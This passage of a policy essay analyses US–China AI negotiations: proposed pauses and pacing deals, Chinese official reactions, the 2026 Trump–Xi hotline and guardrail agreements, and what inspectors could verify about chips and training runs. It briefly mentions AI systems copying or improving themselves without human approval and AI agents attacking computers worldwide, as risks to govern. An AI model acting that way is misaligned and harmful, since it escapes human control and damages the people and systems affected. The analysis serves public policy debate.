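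The AI Futures Project thinks that the American lead is much too short for making AI safe and that the United States probably needs a deal with China. Lifland reads Amodei as implying that a domestic slowdown could be enough. Lifland's group wants a pause before any negotiation, partly to convince China that Washington is serious.

A pause would be more believable than a speech because it would require a sacrifice. But it would also shrink the lead during negotiations. If China is three to eight months behind, it could catch up by drawing the talks out for a year. The group would resume development if the talks failed, but the US government might not recognize the failure until the lead was gone.

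One of Lifland's example deals comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the computing power used to train AI and tracked chips to enforce the limits. The agreement would postpone superintelligence until people knew how to build it safely, which might take decades. The United States would have to give up its technological lead, and everyone would forgo some of AI's benefits.

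Simon Goldstein and Salib argue that China will never sign a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten throttling to get a deal that binds both countries.

Their proposal and Anthropic's could use the same tools, such as chip controls, but in different ways. A threat changes China's choice only if China can avoid the punishment by complying. If Washington keeps the controls whatever China does, China gains much less by complying. The controls would still make racing harder, since chips are most valuable to a country that is racing, but they would no longer give China a reason to sign.

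Others think two countries, or a club of democracies, are too few. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* points out that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whether or not their government had joined Amodei's coalition. It argues that a closed group will struggle with verification and legitimacy, and argues for the United Nations instead.

The point about legitimacy is a good one, because countries that had no part in writing the rules have little reason to admit inspectors, and a developer could move to one of them. But waiting for nearly 200 governments to agree on verification through the UN could take longer than Amodei thinks is available. The United States and China have most of the world's AI chips and all of the leading laboratories, so an agreement between the two would cover most of the danger. They could negotiate first and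 invite others to join later, which is roughly how several nuclear agreements came about.

### Beijing's reply and other Chinese views

Beijing rejected the idea of slowing down. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained of fearmongering and called for "open and inclusive development of AI", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". As Stan observes, the ministry treated a chief executive's personal essay as if it were White House policy.

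Two other researchers, both quoted in China's state-run Global Times, were suspicious of Anthropic in particular. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, noted that the company competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, argued that once people believe AI will decide national security and the future of civilization, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". Because the newspaper is state-run, these remarks may show which criticisms Beijing wanted to publicize more than what Chinese experts think.

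Chinese officials worry about AI. Xi said during his September visit to Washington that AI must develop under human control. The head of the Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks. But as a security ministry, it may be as worried about threats to Party rule as about AI that escapes control.

In March 2024 the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin issued a statement in Beijing with Western colleagues saying that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Amodei now wants to prevent similar behavior with his speed limit. Anthropic acknowledges that more and more researchers in China are concerned about safety, but says their concern has not yet changed what companies do. It points out that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025,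 and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

Scott Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks Beijing's refusal reflects the current rivalry and may not be permanent (Leicht and Singer). China's position could change if its companies see dangerous behavior in their own models. Such evidence would raise China's estimate of r in the game above, and it would be more convincing than any warning from Anthropic, since Chinese officials have reason to distrust a competitor.

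### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. Trump visited Beijing in May, and Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits that visit with making the discussion of AI more pragmatic.

Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. The governments agreed on a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match closely except that the American one uses the term "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports the same two points. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) adds that the two countries would speed up work on military crisis communications.

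These were modest results. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the leaders finished their talks without a formal AI agreement, and that American officials had announced plans for the incident line before the talks began. Trump dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). He was also reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

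Before the third meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and keep human judgment in command (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that one of these was that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

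The meeting went ahead even though the United States restricted Chinese access to rented chips that same week. Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. On this point the Trump administration's position is close to Anthropic's, which is to stay ahead, keep limits on chips, and cooperate where both countries benefit. The next meeting was due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

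The hotline could be useful if AI agents from one country began attacking computers around the world. Without a warning, the other government might think the attack was deliberate and retaliate. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the governments had not said who would staff the hotline or what would happen after an alert.

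A high threshold for alerts would exclude a case like the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, which did little damage but which Amodei considers a warning of catastrophe. A low threshold would require each government to reveal embarrassing failures, and perhaps the existence of secret models, to its main rival. Neither country has promised to slow down or stop anything after an alert.

### What could each side check?

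An agreement on pacing would need much more than a hotline, because each country would have to know the other was keeping its promises. Some parts of AI development are large and hard to hide, but others happen in a few people's heads.

| What to check | How inspectors could check it | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Factory output, sales records, counts on site | Smuggled chips and unreported domestic production |
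| Large data centers | Satellite images, electricity use, cooling equipment | Chips spread over many small sites |
| Large training runs | Computer logs, power use, devices that record chip activity | Training disguised as ordinary use of a model |
| Use of a model in AI research | Evaluators with access to staff and internal systems | Nearly everything, if they lack that access |
| Better algorithms | Interviews and whistleblowers | Work by small teams with few chips |

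A rough calculation shows why the largest training runs are the easiest to find. Suppose a run needs 10^26 operations and each H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second:

1. The run takes 10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.
2. With 100,000 chips, it takes 29 days. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, the site draws 150 to 200 megawatts, as much as a small city, and its buildings and power lines show up in satellite images.
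3. With 1,000 chips, the run takes about eight years. The site draws only 1.5 to 2 megawatts and could fit into an ordinary commercial building.

A country could therefore hide a small site but could not use it to train a frontier model in time to matter. This protection weakens as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^24 in a little over four years. The hidden site could then train it in a month. Any limit on computing power would have to tighten over time, and tighten faster if AI speeds up research.

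Amodei's pacing rules would be among the hardest to verify in China. To enforce a 60-to-90-day wait before a company uses a new model in its research, inspectors would have to know what the company's researchers do every day. Evaluators embedded in the company could find out, but Beijing is unlikely to give Americans employee-like access to DeepSeek, and Anthropic could hardly give Chinese inspectors access to its secrets. The computing limits the AI Futures Project prefers would be easier to apply internationally, since inspectors can measure electricity and count chips without reading anyone's code.

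Chip controls limit how many chips China has, which makes it harder to hide a large project. But they also give Chinese companies a reason to conceal the chips they smuggle, which are the ones an inspector would most need to find. If China declared those chips, it would be admitting to smuggling. An agreement might therefore need an amnesty for chips already in the country, which would reward the smugglers.

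Singer warns that the science of verification is at an early stage and that nobody yet knows what is technically possible. IFP recommends using the new dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to work together on the technology. Such work would be useful even if no deal were in sight. The forum post *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, which discusses how a deal might happen, predicts that a president will have to make critical decisions quickly, in the middle of a crisis and with whatever tools exist by then, rather than after a multiyear process to build an expert bureaucracy.

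### Which positions are compatible?

Most people in this debate could support the same first steps: a hotline, shared methods for testing models, human control of major military decisions and research on verification. These steps would not require China to accept American dominance or the United States to give up chip controls, and the two governments have already agreed on some of them. Cooperation against AI-designed biological weapons might also be possible, for the reason Amodei gave in January.

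A democratic lead and cooperation with China start to conflict when the two sides try to agree to slow down AI development. Anthropic wants to keep the controls on chips, which China wants removed. If Washington will never relax them, it has to offer China something else, such as access to AI's benefits in medicine and science or a promise not to use its lead to change China's government. Amodei's 2024 plan includes the first offer, but the second would contradict it, because he hoped the democratic coalition's success would spread democracy.

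The positions also conflict over timing. Anthropic thinks talks will go best once the United States is far ahead, which it hopes will happen by 2028. But in September 2026 Amodei feared that AI agents could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, the United States cannot wait until it is far ahead to negotiate. Amodei partly avoids this problem by saying that the steps of his plan need not happen in order, but the United States would then have to negotiate with the lead it has now, which may be as short as three months.

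Anthropic and its critics disagree most about how long the lead should last. A temporary lead is compatible with a deal if China can expect a more equal position later. Washington could relax some chip controls in stages as inspectors confirmed that China was keeping to its limits, and restore them if it cheated. Goldstein and Salib's argument points toward a bargain of this kind. To accept such a deal, Amodei would have to be willing to trade the controls and accept that China might eventually have powerful AI too. He has so far argued that the balance would probably not last if both countries had it, so he would also need to believe that the agreement could keep it stable.
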